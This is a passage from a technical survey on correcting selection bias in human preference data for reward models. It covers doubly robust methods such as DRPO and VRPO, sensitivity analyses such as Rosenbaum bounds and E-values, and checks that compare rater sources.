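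Suppose people label a quarter of the pairs, $\hat g$ is 0.7 throughout, and people actually prefer the first image 80% of the time. The target is 1.9 when a person chose the first image and −2.1 when a person chose the second. These targets aren't valid probabilities, but they average 1.1 over the labelled pairs, which brings the average over all pairs to exactly 0.8. If the AI model had memorised the human labels, the residuals would be zero and the average over all pairs would be $0.25 \times 0.8 + 0.75 \times 0.7 = 0.725$. Pham and colleagues avoid this by using a model that someone else trained on other data. Their method nearly matched training on human labels alone, with a quarter as many of those labels. They also chose the labelled pairs at random, so they knew $p$ exactly, which is rarely possible with a pooled dataset.

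A developer without such an outside model can use cross-fitting:

1. Split the comparisons into, say, five parts, keeping those with the same prompt or rater together.
2. Fit the outcome model and the propensity model on four of the parts.
3. Use them to compute predictions, weights and residuals for the fifth part.
4. Repeat until each part has been the fifth, then average the corrected estimates.

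Every comparison helps fit and correct the models, but no model is corrected with labels it was trained on. This requires training each model five times.

Because the errors in the outcome model and the weights multiply, cross-fitting lets developers use flexible models whose errors shrink slowly as data grows. With 10,000 comparisons, chance alone causes an error of roughly $1/\sqrt{10{,}000} = 1\%$. If the outcome model and the weights are each off by about 10%, the product of their errors is also about 1%, so neither has to be nearly as accurate as the final estimate. Statisticians call this approach double or debiased machine learning. *Fisher Random Walk* (2025) applies it to a Bradley-Terry model for comparing language models, with scores that can depend on the prompt in almost any way.

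### From single ratings to pairs

Lin and colleagues, who weighted readers' ratings of texts about the Hong Kong protests, also proposed a doubly robust version of their method, which they call causal preference optimization. It estimates the average rating that readers would give to texts from a language model $\pi$:

$$V(\pi) = E_{t \sim \pi}\big[\hat g(t)\big] + E_{t \sim e}\left[\frac{\pi(t)}{e(t)}\,\big(Y - \hat g(t)\big)\right].$$

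Here $t$ is a text, $Y$ is a reader's rating, and $e(t)$ is the probability that the experiment showed that text. Lin and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased if either $e$ or the outcome model $\hat g$ is correct. Since the experiment fixed $e$, the outcome model mainly reduces noise. A rating of 62 with a weight of 10 adds 620 to a weighted sum, but if the outcome model predicted 60, the residual adds only 20.

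That benefit depends on good predictions. On the comments labelled for hatefulness, the combined method had an estimated reward of 0.245, only 0.001 more than the outcome model alone. On the Hong Kong texts, weights alone did best, with 26.0 against 25.2 for the combination and 22.3 for the outcome model. The outcome model there was a linear regression on categories of words, and it may have added more noise than it removed.

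Lin and colleagues then corrupted the outcome model by multiplying every rating it learned from by −1, so that it would favour the least persuasive texts. In 600 comparisons judged by GPT-4, using this outcome model alone produced clearly worse texts than using the original alone. The combined method improved slightly, which the researchers could not explain. These results are limited by the judge, because GPT-4 agreed with people only slightly more than chance would predict. People agreed with one another no better, so persuasiveness may simply be hard to judge. The weights were also sound throughout, so the experiment did not test whether the method works when the weights are wrong but the outcome model is sound, as a doubly robust method should.

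Lin and colleagues left paired comparisons to future work, and Xu and colleagues took them up in 2025 with doubly robust preference optimization (DRPO). It estimates how often people would prefer a response from a new language model $\pi$ to one from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the model that wrote the responses in the data. For a prompt $x$ with responses $y_1$ and $y_2$, and a label $L$ that is 1 if $y_1$ won, DRPO computes

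$$\psi = \frac12\sum_{a=1}^{2} E_{y\sim\pi}\big[\hat g(x;y,y_a)\big] + \frac12\left[\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)}{\hat\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)} - \frac{\pi(y_2\mid x)}{\hat\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\right]\big(L - \hat g(x;y_1,y_2)\big)$$

and averages $\psi$ over the dataset. The first half draws new responses from $\pi$ and predicts how often they would beat the recorded ones. The second half corrects those predictions with the recorded label.

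Suppose $\pi$ is 1.5 times as likely as $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ to write $y_1$ and half as likely to write $y_2$, and the outcome model predicts that 70% of people prefer $y_1$. The correction is $\frac12(1.5 - 0.5)(0.3) = +0.15$ if the rater chose $y_1$ and −0.35 if not. These corrections average zero if the true figure is 70% and +0.05 if it is 80%. A record's correction is always zero when the two ratios are equal.

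Xu and colleagues prove that, as the number of comparisons grows, the estimate converges to the true preference share if either $\hat g$ or $\hat\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is right. If both are nearly right, its error approaches the smallest that any regular estimator can achieve. They also prove that the language model that maximises the estimate, minus a small drift penalty, is then close to the best available one, even if people's choices don't follow a Bradley-Terry model. If the choices do follow one, the bound on the lost reward contains the product of the reward model's error and the response model's error. The bound for ordinary reinforcement learning contains the reward model's whole error, and the bound for DPO contains the response model's whole error.

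All three results assume that the probability ratios have an upper limit. The proofs bound the bias by the largest ratio times the product of the two errors. The 300-token response in the earlier example had a ratio of 380, and with a ratio that large, two small errors could cause much more bias than their product suggests.

### How DRPO performs

Xu and colleagues first tested the estimate in a simulation where they knew the correct value. They fine-tuned a language model with 125 million parameters to continue movie reviews, and used a sentiment classifier to simulate a rater who prefers positive ones. They then trained a second model with DPO on the simulated choices. The simulated rater would prefer the second model's reviews 68.1% of the time.

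They made the outcome model wrong by replacing its predictions with random numbers between 0 and 1, and made the weights wrong by calculating them with the language model before fine-tuning. They repeated each of the four combinations 500 times. With both parts right, the error was close to zero at 1,500 comparisons. With one part wrong, the error was larger but still shrank considerably. With both wrong, it barely fell after 800 comparisons.

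They repeated the test with a 7-billion-parameter model. The table converts their results to root-mean-square errors in percentage points.

| | 500 comparisons | 1,000 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 4.7 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| Wrong outcome model | 15.8 | 13.7 | 12.9 |
| Wrong response model | 25.9 | 14.6 | 9.2 |
| Both wrong | 51.5 | 26.3 | 21.4 |

Having one part right helps, but the error in the second row levels off at about 13 points. It should shrink towards zero, because the response model is correct there. A plausible cause is that the researchers clipped the ratios at 100.

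Next they trained language models on real comparisons. For summaries of Reddit posts, they used the TL;DR dataset, whose responses came from several models. They approximated $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ with a single public model trained on a filtered part of the data, so the weights were wrong. GPT-4o-mini still preferred DRPO's summaries to those of ordinary reinforcement learning, DPO and seven DPO variants. Against the variants, DRPO's win rate ranged from 57.5% to 98.5%. All seven rates are multiples of 0.5 points, which suggests about 200 test prompts and a margin of error of about 7 points, so the narrowest win is only just distinguishable from a tie.

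The results on HH-RLHF are weaker. DRPO did best on that dataset's own prompts when its outcome model could represent circular preferences, in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. With a Bradley-Terry outcome model, it beat ordinary reinforcement learning 57% of the time but only matched DPO.

*Doubly robust alignment for LLMs*, a set of slides on the method by Xu, Ye and colleagues, lists how often each trained model beat the starting model on other prompts, those of the benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0. DRPO won 84.8% of the time and plain DPO 84.1%. Of three variants designed for datasets with some flipped labels, two won 84.3% and 85.7%, and the third, Dr. DPO, won 90.9%. DRPO did about as well as the first two but clearly worse than Dr. DPO. Xu and colleagues suggest that an outcome model that allows for flipped labels would improve DRPO, which is reasonable but untested.

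The training procedure also departs from the theory. At each step, the developer draws two or three new responses per prompt from the current language model, and training makes each of them more likely in proportion to its predicted chance of beating a recorded response. Training also makes each recorded response more or less likely according to its residual multiplied by the probability ratio. But the procedure limits this ratio to between 0.04 and 2.5, so a response whose correct weight is 380 gets a weight of 2.5. With these limits, training depends mostly on the outcome model, and the guarantee for a correct response model no longer applies. The published algorithm also omits cross-fitting, which Xu and colleagues recommend when both models come from the same data.

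### More precision for the same reward

DRPO trains a language model without producing a reward. Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning*, use a similar correction that can also train a reward model. Their method, variance-reduced preference optimization (VRPO), starts with the usual Bradley-Terry loss $\ell$ and adds two terms. Let $\bar\ell_{\hat g}(y,y')$ be the expected loss on a pair if the outcome model $\hat g$ supplied the label. For each record, the new loss is

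$$\ell(y_1,y_2,L) - \bar\ell_{\hat g}(y_1,y_2) + E_{\tilde y_1,\tilde y_2 \sim \hat\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\bar\ell_{\hat g}(\tilde y_1,\tilde y_2)\big].$$

The last term uses new pairs of responses, which the developer can generate in any number because they need no human labels.

If $\hat\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model that generated the data, the two added terms cancel on average, however bad the outcome model is. If the outcome model is correct, the first two terms cancel on average. The remaining term uses correctly labelled pairs from the wrong distribution of texts, which is harmless when the Bradley-Terry model is correct and the reward model is flexible enough, as in the earlier example of summaries and stories. Ye and colleagues call this double robustness a "byproduct" of their method.

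Combining weights with a model of preferences is mainly meant to reduce variance. When a reward model cannot fit everyone's choices, the best fit depends on which responses happen to be in the data, and averaging over many new responses reduces that dependence. Ye and colleagues point out in an earlier version of the paper that the advantage disappears in large samples if the reward model is correct, or if $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ always gives the same response to a prompt.

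In a simulation with movie reviews, VRPO earned a reward of about 0.95 out of a possible 1 with both parts right, 0.8 to 0.95 with one right, and below 0.8 with neither. On HH-RLHF, an AI judge preferred its responses to DPO's about 80% of the time. It also did better than DRPO on AlpacaEval, beating the starting model 93.8% of the time. The gains were smaller on TL;DR, where the response model was wrong. For the HH-RLHF runs, Ye and colleagues replaced the usual loss with a hinge loss, which stops penalising a pair once the gap is large enough. That change alone made DPO worse, so it doesn't explain the improvement on HH-RLHF. As with other replacement losses, the fitted gaps are no longer log-odds.

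These are good results, but they are not evidence that VRPO corrects for selection. With the right response model, VRPO targets the same reward as ordinary training on the same data, so in the running example it would still give 64%.

### Prompts, raters and fixed pairs of models

DRPO changes the target, but only for responses. It averages over the prompts in the dataset, and neither of its models takes the rater as an input, so it would leave the running example at 64% even if the pool recorded which raters were experts.

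To use the general formula at the start of this section, a developer would have to add the rater's type to the outcome model's inputs and average the model's predictions over the target population's prompts and raters. The developer would also have to generate responses to those prompts and weight the residuals for prompts, raters and responses together. Each additional factor makes extreme weights more likely and adds another propensity that the developer could misestimate.

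DRPO also assumes that both responses in a pair are drawn independently from the same model. A mixture of models still satisfies this assumption if each response is drawn independently from the mixture. The assumption fails when a source always pairs a strong model with a weak one, as part of Dolci Instruct DPO does.

Suppose people prefer the strong model's response in 90% of such pairs. Half of all responses in the data come from each model, so a developer would correctly estimate $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ as an even mixture of the two. If we compare a response from the strong model with one drawn from this mixture, half of the time both come from the strong model, and people prefer the first in 50% of those cases by symmetry. Overall, people would therefore prefer the strong model's response to one from the mixture $0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.9 = 70\%$ of the time.

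DRPO gets this example wrong if its outcome model is uninformative and predicts 50% for every pair. If the two models never write the same response, the ratio is 2 for strong responses and 0 for weak ones. The correction averages $\frac12 \times 2 \times (0.9 - 0.5) = 40$ points, so the estimate is 90% instead of 70%. The method fails to repair the outcome model, even though the probability of each individual response is right, because it treats the recorded opponents as a fair sample of the mixture. In this data, strong responses only face weak ones.

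As with weighting alone, the remedy is to use propensities for pairs. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) does this for leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena. Its propensity is the probability that a given pair of language models has a human label for a given prompt. The paper combines this with an outcome model, which can be an AI judge, to estimate each model's average win rate or another ranking score. The method suits a site that shows some pairs of models much more often than others, but it ranks whole models, whereas a reward model has to score individual texts.

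If a source always pairs the same strong writer with the same weak one, it has no comparisons between two strong responses, and even pair propensities cannot make up for that. For those comparisons, the combined estimate is just the outcome model's prediction, with no residuals to correct it.

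## How strong would unrecorded selection have to be

Every correction described so far needs a record of what drove the selection. If nobody noted who was an expert, adjustment, weighting and doubly robust estimation all leave the running example at 64%, a reward gap of +0.58. In this situation, the developer can use sensitivity analysis. They assume a maximum strength for the unrecorded selection, work out the range of true gaps compatible with it, and raise the assumed strength until the conclusion no longer holds. The evidence on these methods comes from medicine, social policy, simulations and proofs, and none of it comes from real preference data.

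### From smoking to reward gaps

*A simple sensitivity analysis for observational studies* (Zhang and Small, 2026) traces the idea to an argument about smoking. In 1958 the statistician R. A. Fisher suggested that an unknown gene might make people both smoke and get lung cancer. Cornfield and colleagues answered a year later that such a gene would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers to explain the difference in cancer rates, which they thought implausible. Researchers have since found a genetic variant that affects both, but two copies of it multiply the odds of lung cancer by only about 1.7. Even if every smoker had two copies and no non-smoker did, the variant could explain a ratio of only about 1.7, while a large study of matched smokers and non-smokers found a ratio of 9.17.

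The same reasoning works for a reward gap. If wins for a response are $k$ times as likely to enter the pool as losses, the recorded gap is too high by $\ln k$. In the running example, the detailed answer won 640 comparisons and lost 360, so its lead disappears at $k = 640/360 \approx 1.78$. If $k$ is any larger, most people in the target population prefer the short answer.

People who prefer the detailed answer actually enter the pool at 1.93 times the rate of those who prefer the short one. Experts enter at six times the rate of lay people, but the ratio between the two preference groups is smaller because expertise only partly determines taste. In the target population, experts are a third of those who prefer the detailed answer and a thirteenth of those who prefer the short one. The correct gap is therefore $0.58 - 0.66 = -0.08$.

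A developer who knows none of this can still calculate the range for each assumed limit on $k$, allowing for imbalance in either direction.

| Largest imbalance allowed | Prefer the detailed answer | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | +0.58 |
| 1.25 | 59% to 69% | +0.35 to +0.80 |
| 1.5 | 54% to 73% | +0.17 to +0.98 |
| 1.78 | 50% to 76% | 0 to +1.15 |
| 1.93 | 48% to 77% | −0.08 to +1.23 |
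| 3 | 37% to 84% | −0.52 to +1.67 |

These ranges don't account for chance. Zhang and Small account for it by starting from the end of the confidence interval nearest to no effect. With 1,000 comparisons, that end is 61%, and an imbalance of 1.57 is then enough to put the sign in doubt.

### Rosenbaum bounds, the marginal sensitivity model and the E-value

It is hard to guess how much more likely wins are to enter a pool than losses. It is often easier to compare people, for example by guessing how much more likely experts are to volunteer than lay people. Most sensitivity models therefore limit how much unrecorded characteristics can affect a person's chance of receiving a treatment, which here means entering the pool. Let $e(x,u)$ be that chance for someone with recorded characteristics $x$ and unrecorded characteristics $u$.

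Rosenbaum's model compares two people with the same recorded characteristics and assumes that their odds of entry differ by at most a factor $\Gamma$:

$$\frac1\Gamma \le \frac{e(x,u)/(1-e(x,u))}{e(x,u')/(1-e(x,u'))} \le \Gamma.$$

The marginal sensitivity model, which Tan introduced in 2006, compares one person with the average for people who have the same records:

$$\frac1\Lambda \le \frac{e(x,u)/(1-e(x,u))}{e(x)/(1-e(x))} \le \Lambda.$$

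Here $e(x)$ is the ordinary propensity, which ignores $u$. Two people who are each within a factor $\Lambda$ of the average can differ from each other by a factor of up to $\Lambda^2$. A value of 1 in either model means the hidden traits have no effect on entry. *Calibrating confounding strength in sensitivity models for weighting estimators* (Baitairian et al., 2025) says that Rosenbaum's model suits matched pairs, while the marginal model suits inverse propensity weighting because it limits each weight.

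In the running example, experts enter at three times the average rate and lay people at half of it. If entry is rare, odds and probabilities are nearly equal, so expertise has $\Gamma = 6$ and $\Lambda = 3$.

Much smaller values could reverse the sign, because neither model limits how strongly the hidden trait affects preferences. In the worst case, the trait is the preference itself. Suppose the correct weights average $w_1$ for wins and $w_0$ for losses. They must average 1 overall, so $0.64\,w_1 + 0.36\,w_0 = 1$, and the corrected share is $0.64\,w_1$. That share falls to 50% when $w_1 = 0.78$ and $w_0 = 1.39$. The marginal model allows these weights once $\Lambda$ reaches 1.39, and Rosenbaum's model allows them once $\Gamma$ reaches $1.39/0.78 = 1.78$.

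The E-value takes both effects of the hidden trait into account. In Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, $a$ is how many times as common the trait is among people exposed to some risk as among unexposed people, and $b$ is the largest factor by which it multiplies the chance of the outcome. Together they can inflate the ratio between the two groups by at most

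$$B = \frac{ab}{a+b-1}.$$

The same algebra applies to a pool and a target population. Experts are three times as common in the pool as in the target population ($a = 3$) and twice as likely as lay people to prefer the detailed answer ($b = 2$), which gives $B = 1.5$. The share preferring the detailed answer is 64% in the pool, so the true share must be at least $64\%/1.5 \approx 43\%$. It is actually 48%.

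The E-value is the value that $a$ and $b$ would both need in order to explain an observed ratio $R$:

$$E = R + \sqrt{R(R-1)}.$$

Reducing 64% to 50% takes a ratio of 1.28, which gives an E-value of 1.88. If one of the two effects is weaker than that, the other has to be stronger. The formula is for ratios of probabilities, but reward gaps are in log-odds. When the outcome is common, as it is here, *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* recommends taking the square root of the odds ratio first, which gives an E-value of about 2.0. Putting the odds of 1.78 directly into the formula would give 2.95 and make the result look much more robust than it is.

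| Measure | What it limits | Needed to remove the sign | Value for expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k$ | Entry of wins relative to losses | 1.78 | 1.93 |
| Rosenbaum's $\Gamma$ | Odds of entry, one person relative to another | 1.78 | 6 |
| Marginal model's $\Lambda$ | Odds of entry, one person relative to the average | 1.39 | 3 |
| E-value | Effects on entry and on preference, if equal | 1.88 | 3 and 2 |

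Ding and VanderWeele acknowledge that the word "assumptions" in their title needs some care. We don't need to assume anything about the hidden trait to say that it must be at least this strong to explain the result, but we do need an assumption to say that no trait that strong exists.

### Judging what strength is plausible

Zhang and Small also describe a case where a high threshold was misleading. In 1976 Cameron and Pauling reported that 100 terminal cancer patients who took vitamin C lived about 160 days longer than 1,000 similar patients who did not. Even at the lower confidence limit, hidden differences between the groups would have had to add up to 100 days of survival to explain the result. Randomised trials later found no effect. The comparison had not accounted for the stage of the disease, and there was evidence that doctors had declared the vitamin C patients terminal much earlier.

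A common way to choose a plausible strength is to pretend that a recorded characteristic is missing. For the marginal model, Baitairian and colleagues describe the procedure as follows:

1. Estimate everyone's propensity from all the recorded characteristics.
2. Leave one characteristic out and estimate the propensities again.
3. Find the person whose odds changed by the largest factor, in either direction.
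4. Repeat this for each characteristic and for groups of them. Most users take the largest factor as $\Lambda$.

In the earlier case where the developer knows only who has a degree, people with degrees enter the pool at 1.25 times the average rate, and those without at 0.83 times. The benchmark is therefore 1.25, which is below the 1.39 needed to eliminate the detailed answer's lead, so the developer would wrongly conclude that the lead is safe.

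Measuring the effect on the gap is falsely reassuring in the same way. *Sensitivity Analysis for Survey Weights* (2022) proposes reporting how many times stronger than a recorded characteristic a hidden one would have to be to change the direction of a result. Weighting by education lowers the gap by only 0.04, so a hidden trait would have to move it about 14 times as far to change its sign. Expertise moves it 16 times as far as education does, though most people would call an effect that large unlikely. *Sensitivity Analysis for Clustered Observational Studies* (2025) warns that benchmarking cannot rule out omitted confounders.

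A wrong propensity model can also make the benchmark wrong. In a bachelor's thesis, *When the Propensity Model Is Wrong*, Vízner (2026) simulated 5,000 people whose chance of treatment had a curved relationship with one characteristic. When the curve was strongest, a propensity model with only straight-line effects gave a benchmark of 2.11, compared with 2.47 for the correct model, even though calculating the benchmark involved hiding only the other characteristics, which had straight-line effects. In a second simulation, the wrong model omitted a characteristic correlated with another. Its benchmark was too high when the omitted characteristic had a moderate effect (9.2 against 6.6) and too low when the effect was strong (10.2 against 20.1). Vízner recommends repeating the benchmark with a more flexible propensity model. If the benchmark rises and the new model fits held-out data better,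 the first benchmark was probably too low.

Benchmarks are also estimates, and users rarely account for the uncertainty in them, as McClean, Branson and Kennedy (2024) point out in *Calibrated sensitivity models*. Zhang and Small give an example from a study in which girls who lost a sibling got 0.52 fewer years of education. Having a mother who gave birth as a teenager had an effect of only 0.23 years, so a hidden factor no stronger than this could not explain the result. But the confidence intervals overlap, since the effect of a sibling's death could be as small as 0.34 years and that of a teenage birth as large as 0.38.

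Baitairian and colleagues explain that $\Lambda$ can rise as a dataset records more about its raters, though one might expect it to fall. Suppose half of the target population is busy, and a tenth of the busy people are experts. Busy experts enter the pool at twice the average rate, busy lay people at half of it, and everyone else at 1.35 times. If nobody records who is busy, $\Lambda$ is 2. Once the records show who is busy, busy experts are compared with busy people as a group, who enter at only 0.65 times the average rate. Busy experts enter at $2/0.65 = 3.1$ times that rate, so $\Lambda$ rises to 3.1. A value from one dataset may therefore not suit another that records different things.

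Negative controls can provide a lower limit on hidden confounding. These are outcomes that the treatment cannot affect but that probably share its hidden causes. A flu vaccine does not prevent injuries, so if vaccinated people also go to hospital less often for injuries, they must differ from unvaccinated people in other ways. The smallest $\Lambda$ that could explain this false effect is the lower limit, provided both outcomes have the same hidden causes.

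A developer could ask raters about a habit they had before joining the preference pool. If 45% of raters regularly read long articles, compared with 30% of the target population, then readers enter the pool at 1.9 times the rate of other people. Rosenbaum's $\Gamma$ must then be at least 1.9, which is above the 1.78 at which the sign becomes uncertain. The sign could still be correct, because readers may have the same taste in answers as everyone else.

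Another option is to give the strength of the unrecorded selection, $k$, a probability distribution, as *A Bayesian Reinterpretation of Cornfield-Type Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) does. If a developer's beliefs about $\ln k$ follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, there is a 12% chance that $\ln k$ exceeds 0.58 and the sign is wrong. If the developer suspects that wins for detailed answers are overrepresented and centres the distribution on $k = 1.5$, the chance is 37%. A probability is easier to act on than a threshold, but here it depends mostly on the developer's guess.

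### Learning a policy for the worst case

Sensitivity analysis can also guide decisions directly. In economics and statistics, policy learning means using past data to choose a rule for who gets which treatment. The usual method picks the rule with the best estimated average outcome, $V(\pi)$. The robust version picks the rule whose worst case is best:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi\ \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}(\Lambda)} V_P(\pi),$$

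where $\mathcal{P}(\Lambda)$ contains every explanation of the data that the marginal sensitivity model allows.

Earlier methods searched for the worst case numerically with inverse propensity weights, which can be unstable. Hess, Frauen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, derive a formula for it instead. They find the worst average outcome for each treatment and type of person, then average these according to how often the rule assigns each treatment. The limits are sharp, meaning no tighter ones are valid under the same assumptions. Hess and colleagues prove that their estimator has the lowest possible variance and that using it leads to the rule with the best worst-case outcome. The estimator also outperformed earlier methods on synthetic and real-world data.

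In *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2026) use doubly robust scores for decisions with two options. They prove limits on how far the learned rule's worst-case outcome can fall short of the best available, which hold even if the models of outcomes and propensities improve fairly slowly with more data. They applied the method to a US job training programme and to Head Start, which is for preschool children. The standard method recommended job training for nearly everyone. As the assumed confounding grew, the robust method became more selective and favoured people with more education but low past earnings. For Head Start, the standard method enrolled no children, while the robust method prioritised those from families with lower incomes and less educated mothers. Allowing for unrecorded confounding can therefore greatly change a recommendation, but these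 applications don't prove that the robust recommendations would work better.

In the running example, suppose the model starts out equally likely to write either answer, $\beta = 0.1$, and the developer applies this kind of caution by seeking the largest improvement that is certain under the assumed limit on $k$. With a limit of 1.5, the gap is at least +0.17, and the model should write the detailed answer 85% of the time instead of 99.7%. With a limit of 2, the gap could be anywhere from −0.12 to +1.27, so any change might make things worse and the model should stay at 50%.

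Neither paper tests its method on preferences between texts. Both deal with a small set of treatments and an outcome for each person. A language model instead chooses among a practically unlimited number of responses, and each preference label compares two of them. The guarantees also hold only if the true confounding is no stronger than the developer assumed.

### A penalty for doubtful preferences

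*Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models* (Li, Gaur and Aggarwal, 2026) applies worst-case reasoning to a training method similar to DPO. During training, the language model writes new pairs of responses, and a "preference oracle" (such as a group of people or a reward model) chooses between them. The paper assumes that for every pair, the oracle's probability of choosing the first response is within $\rho$ of the true probability.

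For a predicted gap $d$, the expected Bradley-Terry loss is linear in the preference probability $p$, with slope $\log\sigma(-d) - \log\sigma(d) = -d$. Changing $p$ by at most $\rho$ can therefore raise the loss by at most $\rho|d|$. The robust loss assumes this worst case for every comparison, so it equals the usual loss plus $\rho$ times the average of $|d|$.

In the running example, a developer who allows for an error of $\rho = 0.1$ around the recorded 64% gets a fitted share of 54% and a gap of +0.16. If $\rho$ is 0.14 or more, the fitted gap is 0. The actual error is 0.16 and the correct gap is −0.08, but setting $\rho$ to 0.16 still gives a gap of 0 because the penalty can remove an unsupported preference but cannot reverse it.

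During online training, the penalty hardly restrains a model that nearly always writes the same response, because such a model rarely produces two different responses to compare. Li and colleagues give an example with two possible responses, in which a parameter $\theta$ controls how strongly the model favours one of them. The average gap is $2|\theta|\,\sigma(\theta)\,\sigma(-\theta)$, which is 0.42 at $\theta = 2$ but only 0.07 at $\theta = 5$. They use the example to show that the penalty is not convex, which makes the loss harder to minimise.

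They prove that a form of gradient descent approaches a point where the robust loss is nearly flat, though this need not be its minimum. The proof assumes a simplified language model with fixed text features and a finite set of responses. It also measures the error from the true preferences, and the algorithm needs unbiased gradients of the loss under those preferences, but a developer has only the imperfect oracle's labels. The support for the method is mathematical, and they report no experiments on real preferences. None of the three papers computes a sensitivity range for a trained reward model.

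### Ranges too wide to rank responses

Under realistic limits on selection, we may be too uncertain to rank most responses. If the imbalance could be as large as $K$ for every pair, every reward gap in a flexible reward model is uncertain by $\ln K$ in either direction, so the model can rank two responses only if the recorded majority is larger than $K/(1+K)$, which is 60% for $K = 1.5$ and 67% for $K = 2$. Morandi and Viswanathan assumed that dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to click as satisfied ones. A similar imbalance between wins and losses would require a majority of about 71%, and many pairs of good answers will not have a majority that large.

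Indirect comparisons are even less certain, because adding the gaps also adds their margins. With $K = 2$, a lead of 1.5 calculated by adding the gaps from two comparisons could be anywhere from 0.11 to 2.89.

Using a single limit for the whole pool is part of the problem, since that limit has to cover the most heavily selected comparisons. *Confounding Heterogeneity in Multivariate Sensitivity Analysis for Observational Studies* (2026) finds that analyses with a single parameter can misjudge how sensitive a conclusion is when confounding differs between outcomes. A developer could set a separate limit for each source, low where raters had to judge every pair they saw and high where they chose what to rate.

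If a range is still wide after that, the ranking depends as much on an assumption about who entered the pool as on the recorded choices. A single score of +0.58 doesn't show this. The calculation also shows which rankings are safe. If 95% of raters prefer a refusal to instructions for a crime, the gap is +2.94, and it would still be +0.64 if wins for the refusal were ten times as likely as losses to enter the pool. The developer can then spend money on better-sampled labels for the uncertain pairs.

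Wide ranges can also expose errors in other models. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (Taufiq, 2024) derives limits that hold under any amount of confounding and uses them to test "digital twins", computer simulations of real systems such as patients. A prediction outside the limits must be wrong, although the limits do not identify the right one. Similarly, if a reward model from another company put the detailed answer ahead by 2.5, it would be wrong for this target population unless $k$ were below about 0.15, meaning that losses for that answer were nearly seven times as likely to enter the pool as wins.

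When the limits are too wide to justify assigning a treatment, Jin and colleagues consider letting people choose their own, since they know things about their situation that aren't in the records. A chatbot could do the same by giving the short answer first and then offering the detailed one.

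## Checking and anchoring a correction with better-sampled data

When a sensitivity range is too wide to rank two responses, the developer needs new information. Comparing the sources in a pool provides some of it with little effort. The rest has to come from people sampled from the target population, or from collecting data in a way that leaves less to correct. The detection tests below use real preference datasets, and the length experiment uses edited responses from a real pool of seven sources. The tests of anchoring use simulated bias or AI judges.

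### Two groups, same pairs

Suppose the 1,000 comparisons in the running example came from two sources of equal size. Experts are 75% of the raters in source A and 45% in source B, so the detailed answer wins 70% of the time in A and 58% in B. The difference cannot come from the answers, because everyone compared the same two, and at four standard errors it is too large to be chance.

Real sources rarely share pairs, but MultiPref comes close to this design. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), two experts with graduate degrees in the relevant field and two crowdworkers judged each of MultiPref's 10,461 comparisons. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) found that among the 2,885 comparisons on which each group was unanimous, the two groups gave different verdicts on 23.6%, counting ties, and chose opposite winners on 9.2%.

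That is weaker evidence of a difference in taste than it seems, because people also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs again after three days and preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. People would agree with themselves this often if they picked their usual favourite 80% of the time, since $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$. If experts and crowdworkers were all this consistent and had the same favourites, two unanimous groups of two would still choose opposite winners with probability

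$$\frac{2 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2^2}{(0.8^2+0.2^2)^2} \approx 11\%.$$

This is only a rough guide because the tasks differ and the formula ignores ties, but noise alone could produce a figure like 9.2%. A fairer test would split each comparison's four raters into two pairs at random and check whether experts and crowdworkers disagree more than the random pairs do.

A consistent direction is better evidence. Switching from expert to crowd labels moved the win rates of MultiPref's six language models by between −2.1 and +2.8 points, with a standard deviation of 1.9. Chance would produce shifts of roughly 1 point. The ranking of the six models stayed the same, but as Jha points out, a stable ranking is weak evidence about the individual labels that a reward model is trained on.

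Having groups of raters judge the same pairs reveals differences in their taste or instructions, but misses any selection the groups share. If experts made up 60% of both sources, both would give the same estimate of 64%, which would be wrong for the target population. The test also needs individual raters' labels on shared pairs. PRISM has only one participant per conversation, and HelpSteer2 contains aggregated scores without rater identities.

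### Does the source still predict the label?

If the sources have no pairs in common, the developer can use a model to control for differences in the text. One option is the earlier model in which each group of raters has its own taste for features of a response, with sources in place of groups. If raters in every source had the same tastes, every source's adjustment $u_s$ would be zero. In the example, the gap is +0.85 in source A and +0.32 in source B, so $u_s$ for detail is about +0.26 for A and −0.26 for B.

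Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, found such features automatically in seven datasets. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that uses a few of 32 learned features to describe how two responses differ. A language model named each feature, and they measured how well it predicted the label, controlling for length. Reddit users preferred informal language and jokes, while raters in HH-RLHF and PRISM disliked them. Refusing a request lowered a response's win rate by 31 points in Chatbot Arena, while complying with a violent or illegal request lowered it by 14 points in HH-RLHF. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) compared three datasets and found mostly similar preferences, but raters in MultiPref and PRISM favoured politeness and voters in general arena data did not.

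Movva and colleagues acknowledge that these associations may not be causal. The datasets also have different prompts, and a joke may suit a Reddit thread better than a conversation about religion, no matter who is judging.

The test can also miss a real difference between sources when the text reveals which source it came from. If all the niche medical questions come from a source full of experts, a flexible reward model learns the experts' preferences on those questions, and adding the source's name doesn't improve its predictions. The test cannot compare preferences for a feature that hardly varies within pairs of responses. Responses in PRISM often differ in whether they engage with a controversial topic, while those in Community Alignment differ more in content and values. A developer can check how much each feature varies within pairs before paying for any labels, because finding the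 features requires only the responses.

### Holding out a whole source

Another check is to leave one source out of a reward model's training data and test the model on that source. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied how strong models learn from weaker ones and, for reference, also trained reward models on each dataset's original labels. The table gives the accuracy of their 8-billion-parameter Llama models.

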